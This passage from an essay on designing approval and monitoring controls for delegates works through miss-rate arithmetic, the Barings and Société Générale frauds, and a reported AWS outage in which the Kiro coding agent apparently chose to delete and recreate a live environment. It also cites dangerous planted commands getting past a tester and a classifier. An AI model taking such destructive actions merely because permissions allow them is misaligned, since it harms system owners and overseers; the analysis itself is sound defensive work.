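If the company holds the first payment for three days, and this gives the detector's reviewers time to act on every true alert, *s* rises to 60% and the benefit of a phone call falls to about $14, which is less than the call costs. The company could then phone only about the changes the detector flags, but it would have to accept the 40% of frauds the detector misses, and some suppliers would be paid late. If a diverted account usually receives two payments before anyone complains, the benefit rises to about $29 and the call is worthwhile again.

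An agent should need approval before it grants payment rights to a second agent, because that one decision can lead to many payments. Such grants are also rare, so the approver has time to ask why the second agent needs the permission.

The base rate is the hardest of these figures to know, especially for a company that has never found a fraud. It can instead work out the base rate at which approval pays for itself, which for bank details is

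*K* / (*a* × (1 − *s*) × *L*) = 25 / (0.9 × 0.94 × 20,000) ≈ 0.15%,

or about one change in 680. It is easier to judge whether fraud is more common than that than to estimate its exact frequency.

### How much gets past two layers

For the riskiest actions, a company will want both approval and monitoring. Suppose detection misses 40% of misuse and the approver misses 50%. If their errors are independent, the share that passes both is

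0.4 × 0.5 = 20%.

If the errors of detection and the approver overlap as much as possible, the approver misses every case that detection misses. 40% of cases then get past both, and adding the approver catches no more cases. The important figure is therefore the approver's miss rate on the cases that detection misses, which is 50% in the first calculation and 100% in the second.

In Anthropic's test with planted commands, 10.4% of the dangerous commands got past both the tester and the classifier. This was closer to the 11.0% expected if their errors overlapped completely than to the roughly 9.5% expected if their errors were independent.

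The 20% also excludes frauds found only after the money is gone. Of 100 fraudulent payments, the approver stops 50, detection later finds 30, and nobody finds the other 20. If the transfers become final before detection finds the fraud, the company loses all 50 payments that the approver didn't stop. Finding the 30 may still expose the thief and prevent later thefts.

### Letting one control trigger another

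The company can require approval for routine actions only when they look unusual. In the table, requiring approval for an ordinary payment to a known supplier has a benefit of only $0.50. Suppose a detector flags one payment in a hundred, and flagged payments are 90 times as likely as average to be misuse, as in the earlier example of 50,000 sessions. If nothing else changes, requiring approval for a flagged payment has a benefit of about $45, well above the $5 cost.

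This arrangement saves a lot of work, but it is weaker than two separate layers because the approver never sees what the detector misses. With the miss rates above, the detector finds 60% of misuse and the approver stops half of that, so together they stop only 30% in advance. An approver who reviewed every action would stop 50%. A risk score is a good way to add approval to actions that would otherwise have none, but a poor reason to remove approval from changes to bank details.

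A monitor can also compare approvals against a baseline. It could flag a manager who starts approving requests at midnight, or who approves one employee's requests in seconds but takes minutes over everyone else's.

Stopping an agent can require less agreement than restarting it, as in AWS's recommended containment procedure. AWS warns that if only people can stop an agent, it may keep running for hours before anyone responds.

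In an emergency, the harm from waiting can outweigh everything else in the rule. If a doctor needs a patient's record immediately, no plausible reduction in snooping justifies a 20-minute wait for approval. The hospital should allow the access at once and review it afterwards. The permission should expire within hours, and someone other than the person who used it should compare the actions taken with a record of the emergency.

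Later review is a poor substitute for approval when an action can't be undone. An administrator using an emergency account may need to restart servers alone but rarely needs to delete backups alone, so the company can still require a second person to approve the deletion. Review also depends on emergencies being rare. The Norwegian hospital staff opened about 50,000 patient records by authorising themselves. Reviewing those records at ten minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours.

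### Barings: one trader in charge of both sides

The collapse of Barings, a British merchant bank, shows how quickly a slow loss can accelerate. Nick Leeson was general manager and head trader of its Singapore futures subsidiary. Barings had authorised him to trade on price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which was supposed to involve little risk. He secretly bet on the direction of Japanese markets instead.

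According to British finance minister Kenneth Clarke's summary of the official inquiry into the collapse of Barings (Hansard, 1995), the bank's trader Nick Leeson also ran the back office that processed the paperwork for his trades, which let him hide losses in an account that the London office never analysed. In 1994, the bank's internal auditors recommended taking the back office away from him, but Barings did not do so.

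The cumulative loss was over £20 million at the end of 1993, over £200 million a year later, and £827 million by the end of February 1995. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), the bank might have survived if someone had discovered the position in December 1994, when the bank's recorded capital was about £350 million. In early February 1995, Leeson had recovered that year's losses to date. Most of the final loss came in the last two weeks, with a quarter of the total in a single day.

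For two years, a monthly check could have saved the bank, but by late February even a daily one might have been too slow. The formula for steadily growing harm would have been badly misleading here, because how much the bank could lose the next day depended on the size of Leeson's bets, not on its losses so far. A company should therefore set its controls based on how much a delegate could lose before the next check.

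The transfers from London were also an obvious place to require approval. Leeson needed the money to cover his losses, and London sent it without independently checking his requests. Barings was apparently lending clients more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral. The transfers were large and hard to recover, and someone in London already had to make them. Asking the supposed clients to confirm their debts would have provided evidence outside Leeson's control.

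The inquiry could not establish Leeson's motives or whether he acted alone, partly because legal obstacles prevented it from seeing some Singapore documents. Leeson declined to cooperate, and his solicitors said its conclusions were inaccurate in various respects. But the failure to separate the two jobs is clear without his account.

### Société Générale: alerts that nobody pursued

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, built up enormous unauthorised bets on stock indexes and entered fictitious trades that seemed to cancel out their risk. He did this even though the bank separated dealing from settlement and its controls raised many alerts.

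Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal investigation, identified 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades, of which 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked and 10 had no established link. The first directly linked alert came in June 2006, about 19 months before the bank discovered the fraud. The staff who raised the alerts mostly followed their procedures, which required them to resolve a discrepancy but not to verify the trader's explanation or tell their superiors. Kerviel would supply an explanation or cancel the trade, and they would close the matter. He used forged emails seven times.

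France's banking regulator was harsher about the bank's supervision. In a decision published in the CECEI and Commission bancaire's *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), it found serious failures by Kerviel's managers, reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million. It noted that control staff gave priority to clearing anomalies and that no system counted how many came from the same trader. As a result, several departments each saw a few odd trades without anyone recognizing the pattern.

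Kerviel also exploited detection delays. Trading partners normally confirm trades with a deferred start only a few days before the trades take effect, so he entered such trades and cancelled them before anyone asked for confirmation. He hid profits with accounting adjustments made during the month, because the bank checked these only at month-end. Before becoming a trader, he had worked in a department that monitored trades, according to *Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008), a report by the French finance minister. A check on a fixed schedule is much less useful against a delegate who knows the schedule.

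The supposed second party was a trading assistant who reported to a separate department, but the regulator found that in practice such assistants were not independent enough of traders. Kerviel's assistant entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades and once answered a colleague's question by repeating Kerviel's explanation unchanged. The bank suspected collusion but could not question the assistant during the criminal investigation, and left the matter to the courts. Even an honest assistant who relied on Kerviel's word would have made the same errors as everyone else who relied on it, as in the 40% calculation.

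A baseline for the assistant's own actions could have helped. Adjustments of this kind were usually several hundred thousand euros or less and rarely exceeded €1 million, but the assistant recorded seven of more than €50 million. Requiring independent approval above €1 million would have caused little delay, because so few adjustments were that large.

In January 2008, Kerviel built up a €49 billion position in just over two weeks. A routine check on the bank's exposure to trading partners then flagged eight more trades. This time, staff asked the supposed partner whether the trades were real, and by the next day the bank knew that many were fictitious. The bank sold the position over three days and lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the hidden profits from 2007.

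Even a competent reviewer might not have stopped Kerviel at the first alert. The 74 alerts come from a search made after the fraud was known, and many probably looked like the recording errors that staff handled every day. The bank later checked 315 other traders for the same techniques and warning signs and found no similar fraud. But the check that finally exposed Kerviel took little effort and harmed nobody. Requiring staff to confirm large trades with the other party and to escalate repeated anomalies by one trader could have ended the fraud much earlier.

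### Amazon: an agent with an engineer's permissions

In December 2025, an AI agent was involved in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services that seems to have resulted from an honest mistake. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to change a system used by customers, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

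Amazon disputes this account of the cause. It blames user error involving misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the interruption was brief, affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson quoted by The Stack said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

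Both accounts can be true, since the agent may have chosen a destructive action that the permissions allowed. According to The Decoder, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, although such changes would normally require it.

Faster detection would not have helped much, because a deletion can finish before anyone responds, and rebuilding takes longer than deleting. Deleting a live environment is rare in ordinary work, so requiring approval would cause few interruptions. The loss was apparently small, but the same permission could have allowed far more damage on a more important service, and *L* in the rule should reflect that potential damage.

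Amazon says it has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live (production) systems. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. If the peer reviews only the decision to grant access, and not each change, someone who approves access for a routine repair might never see the agent's later plan to delete the environment.

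The new rule is different from the one described in March 2026 reports, which said Amazon had introduced approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Amazon says those reports, which followed separate outages in its retail business, were false. It attributes one of the outages partly to an AI tool that gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki. A second approver who consulted the same wiki could have made the same mistake. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents.
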